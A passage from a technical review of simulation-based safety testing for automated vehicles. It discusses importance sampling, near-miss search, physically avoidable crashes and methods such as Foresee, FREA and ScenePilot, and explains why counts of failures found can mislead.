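| 2 | 70,100,000 | 1,940,000 | 1,520,000 | 22% |
| 3 | 157,000,000 | 5,740,000 | 3,670,000 | 36% |

Learning the shares took between 35,000 and 49,000 tests, which is few compared with the number saved. The first vehicle was identical to one of the surrogates, and the program correctly gave that surrogate a share of 95%, but a real vehicle will have no exact match. The method also requires that, for every state that is critical for the vehicle, at least one surrogate predicts a nonzero chance of a crash. If all of them predict zero, adjusting their shares does not help.

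A tester can also correct for a mismatch after the tests. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) uses control variates, a statistical method that removes predictable variation from an estimate. If a set of tests happens to include more dangerous cut-ins than expected, the method lowers the estimated crash rate by an amount learned from the vehicle's own results. This correction made the evaluation more efficient, especially for vehicles unlike the surrogates.

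Another option is to retrain the predictor as results come in. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a failure predictor trained on a different agent and update it after every 5,000 tests. They measure the predictor by its *average precision*, which is 1 if it ranks every failure above every success. Over 150,000 tests, average precision rose from 0.08 to 0.16 in a game in which three agents hunt a fourth, from 0.12 to 0.59 in a navigation task, and from 0.18 to 0.27 for a two-legged walker. None of the tasks involves driving, and two of the three predictors were still poor at the end.

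When running many tests is impractical, the researchers keep three existing predictors and adjust only the weight given to each. After 10,000 tests in the navigation task, this gave an average precision of 0.54, compared with 0.21 for retraining. However, one of the three predictors had been trained on the agent under test, so the program only had to identify that predictor. A company testing new software would not have such a predictor.

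To guard against the predictor's blind spots, they choose 20% of the tests at random from normal conditions, whatever the predictor's output. With no random tests, the predictor became too narrow and average precision in the hunting game reached only 0.13. Average precision was 0.15 when half the tests were random, but far fewer tests produced failures. The random share also limits the weights in importance sampling. If a fifth of all tests come from normal conditions, every situation comes up at least a fifth as often as it really does, so no weight can exceed 5. In the example with the merging trucks, about 20 of the 10,000 runs would then include a merging truck even if the predictor scored trucks as perfectly safe, which is more than the five before but still too few to find the problem reliably.

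Predictors can also replace some of the simulation runs. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a model that predicts a test's result with a margin of error. The tester accepts the prediction if the whole range passes or the whole range fails, and otherwise runs the full simulation. For example, if a test fails when two cars come within 1 metre of each other and the margin is 0.5 metres, a predicted gap of 3 metres counts as a pass, but a predicted gap of 1.2 metres requires a simulation. The margin is the model's average error on earlier examples, so errors often exceed it (about 42% of the time if they follow a bell curve). Some accepted predictions close to the pass/fail limit will therefore be wrong, and the tester will not find out without running those simulations.

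*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied importance sampling to a newer version of Autoware in simulated city traffic. It used human drivers as the surrogate and added some exploration to reduce the effect of a mismatch between the surrogate and Autoware. It estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. At that rate, 10,000 miles of random simulation would have given a good estimate. Importance sampling becomes necessary for software that drives as safely as a person, which would need about 10 million miles of random simulation for the same precision.

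The tests also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. Human drivers would not normally stop there, so a surrogate based on human driving does little to predict such a fault. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, a revised account of the method, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They therefore combine the crash-rate test with a fixed set of everyday tasks, such as following another car and responding to a cut-in, at several levels of difficulty.

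## Narrowing the search to near misses and avoidable crashes

A failure predictor can show testers where danger is likely, but they still spend much of the simulation time on uneventful driving before the danger begins. Many of the crashes that follow are also ones no driver could have prevented. Some researchers save time by starting runs close to the danger. Others estimate during the search whether the car could still escape, and direct the search towards crashes that a better driver would have avoided.

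### Working backwards from a known crash

The crosswalk and highway searches ran in simple simulators that compute little more than positions and speeds. A *high-fidelity* simulator also models the sensors, the vehicle's mechanics and the complete driving software, which makes it much slower. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer search a low-fidelity simulator first and use a crash found there as the starting point in the high-fidelity one.

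The approach uses the *backward algorithm*, which other researchers developed for a video game that is hard to explore. Suppose adaptive stress testing finds a crash after 50 steps in the fast simulator. The solver replays the disturbances in the slow simulator up to step 40 and trains a neural network to cause a crash from there, which is fairly easy with only ten steps left. Once a batch of runs contains a crash, the starting point moves back four steps, to step 36, and then further back towards the beginning. The network can choose different disturbances from the original ones, so it may find a crash that resembles the first but suits the slow simulator better.

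Some crashes occur in the low-fidelity simulator only because it is inaccurate. If the program moves the starting point back five times in a row without producing a crash, it discards the original crash as spurious. The first attempts cover only the last few steps of the run, so many spurious crashes take little computation to reject.

The researchers tested the method in a scenario where a pedestrian crosses in front of the modified IDM car from the earlier crosswalk study. The table shows how many steps of the compute-intensive simulator each search took to find a crash.

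| What the expensive simulator adds | Direct search | Backward algorithm | Share of direct search | Backward algorithm, reusing the cheap simulator's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.1 instead of 0.5 seconds | 44,800 | 19,760 | 44.1% | 15,230 |
| Exact values instead of one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 28.5% | 2,840 |
| A filter for noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 41.5% | 2,750 |
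| Simulated lidar (laser ranging) | 135,000 | 6,330 | 4.7% | Not possible |

The low-compute searches took a further 25,600 to 112,000 steps. In the first test, the two stages together took 45,360 steps, slightly more than the direct search, so the method saves compute only if each low-compute step uses much less than a step of the direct search. Reusing the network saved even more in these tests, but in other trials it found no crash. Koren and colleagues suspect that the network had converged on too narrow a range of disturbances.

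They also tried DriveSim, NVIDIA's high-fidelity simulator, where the solver found a crash in 4,060 steps and ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days. The modified IDM still controlled the car, so the result shows that the method works with an industrial simulator, but not whether it works with industrial driving software.

The search stays close to crashes that the low-fidelity simulator can produce. For example, if a car crashes because glare blinds its camera, a simulator that doesn't model cameras can't produce that crash as a starting point for the search. Koren and colleagues accept this bias because they want to find one likely and instructive failure, but they warn that it could cause a serious underestimate of the failure rate.

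### Restarting from near misses

The backward algorithm needs a crash to start from, but Foresee, the program presented in Naziri and Stocco's *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), starts from runs without failures. It finds the near misses in a completed run and simulates those moments again with a small change. In one example, another car crosses the ego vehicle's path too slowly for the two to meet. When Foresee replaces it with a faster car, they collide.

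Foresee first forecasts whose paths could cross, using the positions, speeds and turning rates recorded during the run. It takes every vehicle that came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and every pedestrian within 50 metres, and checks which of them crossed the ego vehicle's path. For the others, it makes small random changes to the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate and checks whether any of the resulting paths passes within two metres of the other road user. It does this because the driving software may behave slightly differently from one run to the next.

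Each of these encounters has a moment of closest approach. Foresee ranks these moments by how likely the encounter is to cause a collision, taking into account whether the other road user is a vehicle or a pedestrian. If two encounters have the same risk level, the one in which the other road user came closer to the ego vehicle's path ranks higher.

Next, Foresee takes the top one, two or four moments of the run and makes a clip of each, with three or five seconds on either side. To recreate the start of a clip, it restores the location, direction and model of every surrounding vehicle. The description does not include their speeds, so a clip may not reproduce the original moment exactly.

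Finally, Foresee makes four variants of each clip by changing the vehicle nearest to the ego vehicle. It either swaps the vehicle for another model of the same type or gives it a random steering angle.

Naziri and Stocco tested two driving systems in CARLA, InterFuser and Transfuser. Both are neural networks that combine camera and lidar data, and both rank near the top of CARLA's public leaderboard. They began with 120 routes and dropped those on which the system already failed. They then compared the moments Foresee chose with moments chosen at random and by SelfOracle, a learned predictor, keeping the clipping and the changes to vehicles the same. The comparison took 34,416 simulations. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with ten-second clips and up to four moments per run.

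| Choice of moments | InterFuser | Transfuser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee found 38.09% more failures than SelfOracle and 128.70% more than random choice. Most of this lead came from InterFuser. On Transfuser, Foresee found 37% more failures than random choice, with a very small effect size of 0.11.

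The researchers also describe Foresee as 1.42 times faster than SelfOracle and 2.49 times faster than random choice. These figures compare the areas under curves that plot collisions found against time. A method that finds more collisions has a larger area even if it doesn't find the first ones any sooner, so the figures partly repeat the result in the table.

To see how much Foresee misses, Naziri and Stocco made a clip around every second of every InterFuser run. This exhaustive search found 233 collisions, and Foresee's best setting found about 40% as many. Foresee found 14.6 collisions per hour of computing, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search, so it is the better choice for a tester with little time. But the exhaustive clips overlap, and several can contain the same dangerous moment, so the share of distinct problems that Foresee missed is unknown.

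Near misses can also guide a search from the beginning. *From Conflicts to Collisions* defines a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within a short time of each other. Its search first collects runs with as many conflicts as possible, even if the vehicles never come very close, and then alters the vehicles involved to turn conflicts into crashes. On a straight road it found up to 12 types of collision, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer, an earlier method that always favours the runs closest to a crash. AV-Fuzzer kept generating new runs from a few similar near-collisions, so most of its crashes were of one type.

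### Why a physical forecast beat a learned one

Foresee's kinematic forecast extrapolates movement and learns nothing from data. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which does learn from data, but only what normal driving looks like. It uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each camera image and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds images like those it trained on more accurately than unfamiliar ones. SelfOracle measures the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, and raises an alarm when this error is unusually large for normal driving.

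Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in a simulator by adding darkness, rain and snow, which the driving networks had not encountered in training. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

In the comparison with Foresee, the weather was sunny and SelfOracle had trained on images from the same map. A car about to cut across the ego vehicle's path may look like any other car, so an autoencoder had little to detect. SelfOracle was also not designed to generate tests. The result is good evidence that unfamiliar images predict collisions with traffic less well than forecasts of crossing paths do. It does not show that physical forecasts are better than learned predictors in general, because SelfOracle was not trained on recorded failures, unlike the predictors of Moss or of Uesato and colleagues.

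The forecast also led to more collisions per moment tested than looking only for nearby road users. With up to four moments per run, Foresee caused 0.34 collisions per moment on InterFuser, compared with 0.09 for a version that used only proximity. On Transfuser the figures were 0.16 and 0.09, although the proximity version found more collisions in total (34 against 28) because it tested more than twice as many moments. The proximity version was a weak baseline because it took encounters in the order they occurred, not by distance.

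Naziri and Stocco then examined what the failures had in common. Using the encounters from the exhaustive search, they trained a classifier to predict crashes from the shortest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. In four of the five traffic situations, it correctly predicted 64% to 86% of the crashes. But across all five, only 12% to 41% of the encounters it flagged ended in a crash.

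The researchers conclude that failures rarely came from one extreme factor. In some left turns across traffic, the vehicles were within 3.3 metres of each other but moving at similar speeds. In another situation, crashes followed encounters at distances of up to 84 metres. A rule such as "time to collision below two seconds" would miss many of these cases, which is an argument for combining several measurements, as a learned classifier does. Some of the examples are odd, such as a group of failures involving vehicles more than 150 metres away with a time to collision of over 1,482 seconds. A vehicle that far away would have to close at more than 15 metres per second to hit the car within a ten-second clip, so the car probably hit something else.

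A few of the failures point to a clear fault that an engineer can work on. In tests with Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, 21 of 30 failures were collisions with fixed objects such as walls and poles. When a neighbouring vehicle strayed into Apollo's lane, the planning software produced a sharp swerve. The steering then began to oscillate, and the car wobbled out of its lane.

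Other failures may be unavoidable. Foresee draws its steering angles from the full range that the simulator accepts, although Naziri and Stocco call the steering changes slight. About three-quarters of the collisions in the main comparison were side impacts with other vehicles, and the ego vehicle may have no room to escape when a neighbour suddenly steers hard into it. Foresee does not check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash.

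### Physically avoidable and controller-avoidable crashes

A crash is *physically avoidable* if some combination of braking and steering would have prevented it, and *controller-avoidable* if the driving software under test could have prevented it. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when an obstacle appears in its lane, and there is no room to swerve. Full braking at 6.5 metres per second squared would stop the car in 17 metres, but the software never brakes at more than 4 metres per second squared, so the car needs 28 metres. If the obstacle is 35 metres away, the software can stop the car in time. If it is 10 metres away, nothing can prevent the crash. At 25 metres, the crash is physically avoidable but not controller-avoidable, so an engineer could make it avoidable by changing the software.

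Ghazal and colleagues use a simple rule, based on free space and stopping distance, to check after a crash whether it was physically avoidable. If it was, they treat this as only weak evidence of a flaw that engineers could correct. Building such a test into the search is more efficient because it keeps the solver from spending time on unavoidable crashes.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, do this by confining an attacking vehicle to situations within the ego vehicle's *largest feasible region*. This is the set of states from which at least one driving policy could avoid a crash. They give each state *s* the value

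V(*s*) = min over driving policies of ( max over future steps of *h* ),

where *h* is −1 while the vehicles are more than 0.1 metres apart and 18 when they are closer. If the best possible driver can keep them apart, the largest future *h* is −1, so V is −1 and the state belongs to the region. If contact is certain whatever the driver does, V is 18.

Nobody can try every driving policy, so Chen and colleagues train a neural network to estimate V from 300,000 recorded interactions. They then train the attacker, rewarding it for reaching a point on the ego vehicle's route rather than for hitting the vehicle. When the ego vehicle has left the feasible region or is about to, they ignore that reward and train the attacker to give the ego vehicle a way out.

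At intersections in one simulated town, the ego vehicle collided in 5.0% of runs, compared with 37.5% when the same kind of attacker had no such limit. A fixed penalty for leaving the region reduced collisions less, to 11.25% of runs. Chen and colleagues wanted a low collision rate because they aim for near misses, but a tester looking for failures would find few this way.

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that FREA's boundary depends on the controller, so it excludes crashes that the tested software cannot avoid but a better driver could. FREA's definition covers every possible policy, so the objection does not apply to it. But it is a fair criticism of the estimate, because the 300,000 interactions came from only two driving programs. If neither program ever swerved at high speed, the data contain no examples of swerving working, and the network may classify the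 crash as unavoidable. One of the programs drove in two-thirds of the data and also controlled the ego vehicle in the main comparison, so in practice FREA's boundary may lie close to the limit of what the tested controller can recover from.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated region was unstable when they changed the training settings, which they attribute to the limited data. Their attacker also did not account for traffic rules. It sometimes crossed a solid line to reach the ego vehicle, and in one run it reversed to make a second attempt.

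*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the feasible region with data from two other planning programs and adds a check on realism. At each decision, a model trained on recorded traffic ranks 3,969 possible movements for the attacking vehicle by probability. The program keeps the top 20 and chooses the one that brings the vehicles closest together while leaving the ego vehicle an escape. This partly restores the attention to likelihood that Du and Driggs-Campbell dropped. But the method checks each movement separately, and a series of individually plausible movements can still be very improbable.

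### Separate scores for risk and feasibility

ScenePilot searches for physically avoidable crashes that the tested software fails to avoid. It gives every moment of a run two scores, one for how likely the software is to crash the vehicle and one for whether any driver could still avoid a crash.

The risk score φ comes from a small neural network with six inputs. The network learns while a solver is creating dangerous encounters, unlike the predictors trained before a search begins. After each 0.1-second step, training moves the score towards 1 if there was a collision, and otherwise towards 0.95 times the score of the next state. A state one second before a certain crash should therefore score about 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60.

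Collisions are rare even in these runs, so Ruan and colleagues add a term based on closeness. If *d* is the distance to the nearest attacking vehicle, each step also contributes

0.95 × (1 / *d* after the step) − (1 / *d* before the step).

These contributions cancel over a long run, apart from the closeness at the start, as the closing rates do in the Stanford project. In theory, this makes each state's score too low by 1/*d*, which the program adds back afterwards. In practice, the cancellation is incomplete because the network cannot return a number below zero. By the published formulas, the final score is therefore never less than 1/*d*, so a car passing harmlessly four metres away scores at least 0.25.

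The training also weights high-risk examples 50 times as heavily as others, which inflates the scores much as balancing a dataset does. If 2% of visits to a given kind of state end in a crash and the rest are harmless, the network learns a score of about 0.5.

The feasibility score σ starts from the RSS safe distances. Ruan and colleagues remove the response time and assume that both vehicles brake as hard as they can, which gives the shortest gap at which braking alone could prevent contact. They also correct for cars that would touch before either has stopped, a case that Koopman and colleagues had found missing from RSS. They calculate a longitudinal and a lateral limit, and if the actual gap is shorter than a limit, they express the shortfall as a fraction of that limit.

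A car that cannot stop in time may still be able to swerve. The program therefore works out in which direction the vehicles would meet first and how long that would take. It then credits the other direction with the distance that the vehicles could gain in that time, ½*at*². With a relative acceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, one second is worth 1.75 metres. The score is

σ = 1 − √(*u*² + *w*²),

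where *u* and *w* are the remaining lengthwise and sideways shortfalls. Shortfalls of 60% and 50% give 0.22, which counts as avoidable. Shortfalls of 80% and 70% give −0.06, which counts as unavoidable.

Ruan and colleagues treat zero as the physical limit, but σ is only a rough estimate. With shortfalls of 60% and 50%, braking alone cannot preserve the gap in either direction, and a collision then depends on whether one vehicle has passed before the other arrives, which the formula does not calculate. As printed, the formula also gives a negative score to any vehicle directly ahead in the same lane, however distant, because the two vehicles already overlap sideways. The program presumably handles that case separately.

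The braking limit introduces an error in the other direction. Ruan and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle can brake at no more than 3.0 metres per second squared, less than half the 6.5 that Ghazal and colleagues use. From 15 metres per second, a car needs 37.5 metres to stop at the lower limit and 17 at the higher one. An obstacle 25 metres ahead would be well within the longer stopping distance, although full braking would prevent the crash. The search may therefore skip some crashes that are only just preventable.

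### How the solver combines the two scores

The solver controls the attacking vehicle and looks for a policy that will

maximise the total of φ over a run, subject to the total of σ being at least ε,

with later steps counting slightly less in both totals. The tester uses ε to set how much room the ego vehicle must have.

The solver also checks σ at each step, because a limit on the total alone would be too loose. If nine steps have a σ of 0.9 and one has −0.5, the average is still 0.76, even though the car had no escape at the decisive step. The solver calculates two advantages for each disturbance, one for risk and one for feasibility. If σ is below ε at the current or next step, the solver learns only from the feasibility advantage. Otherwise, it learns only from the risk advantage. FREA switches between two objectives in a similar way.

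During training, ε cycles through eight values from near 0 up to 0.35, changing every 100 runs. In some of the traffic situations, Ruan and colleagues recorded how often the car crashed at each level. The car crashed less often at higher ε, where it had more room to escape. The collision rate was 38% for ε below 0.1, 7% between 0.3 and 0.35, and zero at 0.35 itself.

### What the collision rates measure

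Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot on SafeBench, a set of standard tests in CARLA, using eight traffic situations with ten routes each. They trained the solver against a driver that had learned with the SAC algorithm, then replayed the resulting scenarios with that driver and two others, one trained with PPO and one with TD3.

| Method | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 58.4% |
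| AdvSim | 58.6% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 62.7% |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | 67.6% |
| SCSG | 73.4% |
| SCENGE | 82.0% |
| ChatScene | 83.1% |
| ScenePilot | 89.3% |

ScenePilot beat ChatScene, the best of the seven baselines, by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Most of that lead comes from its 12-point advantage with SAC, the driver used in training. It was ahead by 7 points with the PPO driver and slightly behind with the TD3 driver, at 85.0% against 85.6%. ScenePilot still causes crashes with drivers it wasn't trained on, but its advantage over ChatScene only partly carries over to them.

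The rate of 89.3% is high partly because of selection. The solver trained for 3,000 runs on each route, and the researchers kept the ten most dangerous. The three drivers are also very limited. Each receives only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate, and whether there is a vehicle in front. They therefore cannot detect a car approaching from the side.

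Better-informed driving systems crashed much less often. In a separate test, the researchers used ScenePilot to generate 100 left turns across oncoming traffic and replayed them with seven driving systems. Transfuser, which uses a camera and lidar, crashed in 16% of them, and CARLA's built-in autopilot crashed in 11%. With KING, an older method, the rates were 4% and 9%. ScenePilot was still the harder test, but these rates give a more realistic idea of how often it makes a capable system crash.

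Ruan and colleagues also report that, excluding the last 0.8 seconds before each crash, moments when a crash was physically unavoidable were rarer in ScenePilot's runs than in ChatScene's. They measured this with σ, which ScenePilot had optimized and ChatScene had not, so the comparison favours ScenePilot. σ also counts some moments as unavoidable crashes that a car with stronger brakes would survive.

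The researchers tested how much each score contributed by using one at a time in two of the eight situations. *Coverage* here means the share of cells in a grid of risk and feasibility values that contain avoidable moments from failed runs.

| | Red-light running: collisions | Red-light running: coverage | Right turn: collisions | Right turn: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 37% | 9.6% | 12% | 18.3% |
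| Feasibility score only | 75% | 8.4% | 74% | 13.3% |
| Both | 93% | 20.9% | 91% | 35.1% |

The combination did best on both measures. But the version with only the risk score used that score as a ceiling, keeping the risk below 1, while the full method tries to make the risk as high as possible. One would expect a ceiling to produce a low collision rate. The ablation therefore does not test maximising risk with no feasibility limit, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the limit helps or only reduces the number of collisions found.

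### Retraining on avoidable crashes

If the crashes are avoidable, a driver should be able to learn to avoid them. Ruan and colleagues retrained the SAC driver separately for each traffic situation, using scenarios from eight of the ten routes, and tested it on the other two. Its average collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after the same training on ChatScene's scenarios.

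This is better evidence than σ that the crashes were avoidable, because the retrained driver avoided most of them while still receiving only four numbers. It could have done so by stopping before the danger arose, since the researchers rejected only versions that completed less than 30% of the route. However, SafeBench's overall score, which also accounts for route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so the driver cannot have relied mainly on stopping.

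The advantage over ChatScene is less certain. With about 40 test scenarios per situation, the two averages correspond to roughly 23 and 43 crashes in 320 tests. ScenePilot's lead comes almost entirely from lane changes (12.5% against ChatScene's 55%) and left turns across traffic (7.5% against 40%). ChatScene's training worked better for an obstacle on a straight road (5% against ScenePilot's 20%) and for an obstacle after a turn (2.5% against 17.5%). The researchers evaluated several versions of each retrained driver and reported the best, without describing a separate set of scenarios for choosing it, so both collision rates look somewhat lower than they would be on new scenarios.

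FREA tests more directly whether unavoidable crashes make poor training material. Chen and colleagues trained one driver in ordinary traffic, one among unrestrained attackers and one among FREA's attackers, and tested all three in ordinary traffic. In one town, the collision rates were 11%, 17% and 3%, respectively. Training with unrestrained attackers made the driver worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to crashes that no policy could have avoided. In a second town, the rates were 39%, 40% and 40%, so neither kind of attacker made much difference.

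## What the failures found say about robustness

When a search finds a crash, developers can repair the software or retrain it. An insurer, a regulator or a manager deciding on a release needs to know how safe the software is, and a list of crashes is much less useful for judging that.

### A minimum failure rate but no maximum

A crash in simulation shows that the driving software can fail when combined with that simulator's sensors, vehicles and traffic. If the disturbances are discrete manoeuvres, with probabilities rather than probability densities, the crash also gives a minimum for the failure rate. In the three-lane highway example, the crash with the braking truck has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the failure rate from that starting point is at least 1 in 10,000. The probabilities of different crashes add up, so two more crashes with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each would raise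 the minimum to 1 in 5,000. This minimum is only as accurate as the disturbance model.

A search doesn't give a maximum failure rate. The 3/*n* rule works for random tests because each run is an independent sample of normal traffic. A solver chooses its own runs, so 2,000 of them without a crash may mean that the software is safe or that the solver looked in the wrong places. Some mathematical methods can prove that a model of a system never fails, but Lee and colleagues explain that these methods scale poorly, so people often apply them to a simplified model or to only part of the system. A tester can also plant known faults in a copy of the software and see how many the search finds. Finding 19 out of 20 would make a search that finds no crashes more reassuring, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

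The number of failures found, like the 18% in the ACAS X tests, is not a failure rate either. Ranking two systems by these counts can even put them in the wrong order.

Suppose car A sometimes fails to brake for a stationary vehicle that comes into view when the car ahead changes lanes. This situation arises on 1 trip in 1,000, and car A crashes 1% of the time it does. Car B never crashes in this situation, but it crashes in 40 others, such as when two cars swerve towards it at once. Each of those arises on 1 trip in 100 million. A tester runs the same search on both cars.

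| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 search runs | 20 | 300 |
| Types of crash | 1 | 40 |
| True crashes per million trips | 10 | 0.4 |

Car A looks 15 times safer than the other car by the number of crashes found and 40 times safer by the number of crash types, but it crashes 25 times as often in normal traffic. A longer search would probably raise both counts, even with no change to either car.

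### Measures an evaluator can report

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the most likely failure found | Whether normal traffic could plausibly produce the failure | The combined probability of all other failures, and any likelier one that the solver overlooked |
| Number of failure types | How many separate problems engineers may have to fix | How often each type occurs, and types outside the search's reach |
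| Share of time in danger | Whether the car drives badly for long periods | A single fatal mistake at the end of a good run |
| Simulator calls per failure | How much computing the search needs | Whether the software is fragile or the solver is good at attacking it |
| Failure rate with a confidence interval | How often the software fails in the modelled traffic | The causes of the failures, and errors in the traffic model |

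Only the failure rate would have ranked cars A and B reliably. The likelihood of the worst case would also have ranked them correctly here, but it can mislead when one car has a single fairly likely failure and another has a million less likely ones. Simulator calls per failure can roughly compare two versions if the solver, budget and starting points are the same. Even then, one version may only have weaknesses that are easier for that solver to find.

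A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the traffic model has half as many cut-ins as real traffic, more runs will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Besides importance sampling, testers can estimate a small failure rate with *subset simulation*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose two vehicles come within 10 metres in 10% of runs, within 3 metres in 10% of those, within 1 metre in 10% of those, and collide in 10% of those. The crash rate is then 1 in 10,000, but the tester only has to estimate four probabilities of 10% each. Practitioners at a car maker told Song and colleagues that they already use similar techniques, but that these become difficult when a scenario has many variables.

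### Testing a new version against the old one

Lee and colleagues' *differential* adaptive stress testing helps show whether a software update has made anything worse. It looks for the most likely scenario in which the new system fails and the old one doesn't. Searching each version separately might turn up many crashes that occur in both.

The tester runs two copies of the simulator that differ only in the system under test. At each step, the solver picks one seed and gives it to both copies. As long as the two systems behave identically, the seed produces the same disturbances in both. Once they respond differently, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different disturbances, such as a pilot turning more sharply in one copy than in the other. This makes the comparison less controlled. The pair of simulators still takes in a seed and returns a reward, so the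 tree search works without modification.

The reward adds up the following terms, where *R* is a fixed bonus.

| | New system | Old system |
|---|---|---|
| Run ends in a failure | +*R* | −*R* |
| Run ends without a failure | Minus the miss distance | Plus the miss distance |
| Runs still going | Logarithm of the disturbance's probability | Logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

The bonus, *R*, has to be large. Suppose *R* is 1,000 and distances are in feet. If the new system fails and the old one keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart, the final reward is 1,600. If both fail, it is zero. But if neither fails, and the aircraft pass 200 feet apart with the new system and 3,000 feet apart with the old one, the reward is 2,800. Ignoring the probabilities, *R* would have to exceed 2,200 for the case where only the new system fails to score higher.

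Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. They ran 2,700 searches in each direction and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each search.

| System that should fail | System that should not | Near mid-air collisions in 27,000 runs | Starting points that led to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The ten best runs from one starting point may be variations on the same encounter, so it is better to compare the number of starting points. If the two systems were equally weak, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20. The result also agrees with random simulation, which is much stronger evidence of which system is safer. Over nearly six million randomly simulated encounters, ACAS X had about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions.

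The individual failures are more useful because they show a drawback of the new design. ACAS X tends to alert pilots later than TCAS, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts. In one dataset it issued 52% fewer. But in one failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and ACAS X's instruction came too late. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both pilots earlier and the aircraft passed safely. In another encounter, where TCAS did worse, it told two pilots to change altitude just as their aircraft crossed, then reversed the instructions. Because the pilots took several seconds to respond, the aircraft crossed three times and nearly collided. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

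Other researchers have applied the idea to driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends running the same tests on successive versions because developers keep revising the models, training data and control policies. As Song and colleagues describe it, the method uses rules about how behaviour should change when a scene changes. One rule might be that a car should not speed up when it starts to rain. An evolutionary search varies the scenes and the changes to find cases where two versions differ most in how they break the rules. This can reveal that a new version is worse before it causes a crash, but an engineer still has to check whether each difference is a fault or an improvement.

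### Scenarios that are too hard or too easy

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most methods for generating dangerous scenarios don't test driving software fairly. Some scenarios are so extreme that the car cannot avoid a crash, so good software fails (*false rejection*). Bad software can pass when a scenario is so mild that even a careless driver would pass (*false acceptance*).

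As evidence of false rejection, they cite several analyses of who caused the crashes in simulated tests.

| Test method | Crashes | Share not attributable to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 79% |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 32% |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning controls the other vehicles | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |

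The analyses covered different driving systems and may have judged fault differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. They still show that a raw crash count can be badly misleading, but they don't suggest that reinforcement learning is especially prone to producing misleading counts.

Counts can also include the same crash many times. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of DoppelTest, a test generator that produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios. Only four were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in objects that should not have affected the car's driving.

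Li and colleagues illustrate false acceptance with a car merging onto a main road as another approaches at the same speed. Suppose the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the merge point. If both cars hold their speed, they can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If the merging car starts 50 metres away and the tester places the other car at random within 200 metres, a merging car that never checked for traffic would pass 90% of the tests.

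Li and colleagues make the same objection to crash rates per mile, which are hard to interpret without knowing how many conflicts a car has faced. The objection is fair when a crash rate is given on its own, but weaker against comparisons like Waymo's with human drivers in the same areas, because those drivers also cover many easy miles.

Their alternative is to calculate the hardest scenario that the car can still handle. The ego vehicle approaches a junction where another car has the right of way and drives at the speed limit, *v*. A third vehicle stands still on the far side. The ego vehicle can safely go first if

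*T* ≤ *x*ₐ / *v* and *B* ≤ *x*f,

where *T* is the time it needs to reach the crossing point while accelerating, *B* is the distance it then needs to stop, and *x*ₐ and *x*f are the distances of the approaching and stationary vehicles from that point. In one test of CARLA's built-in autopilot, the car started 11.05 metres from the crossing point at 5 metres per second. In the hardest manageable case, the approaching car was 27.6 metres away and the stationary one 12.6 metres beyond the junction. If either was any closer, the car should have waited. The other vehicles obey the traffic rules, so the ego vehicle is responsible for any crash.

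The researchers tested eight driving systems near this limit. Four were conventional systems with separate modules for tasks such as planning, and four were built around a learned model that handles the whole driving task. All eight sometimes set off when they should have waited. At junctions with yield signs, seven did so in 48% to 72% of tests. The researchers chose tests near the limit, so these percentages are not crash rates for real junctions.

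### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

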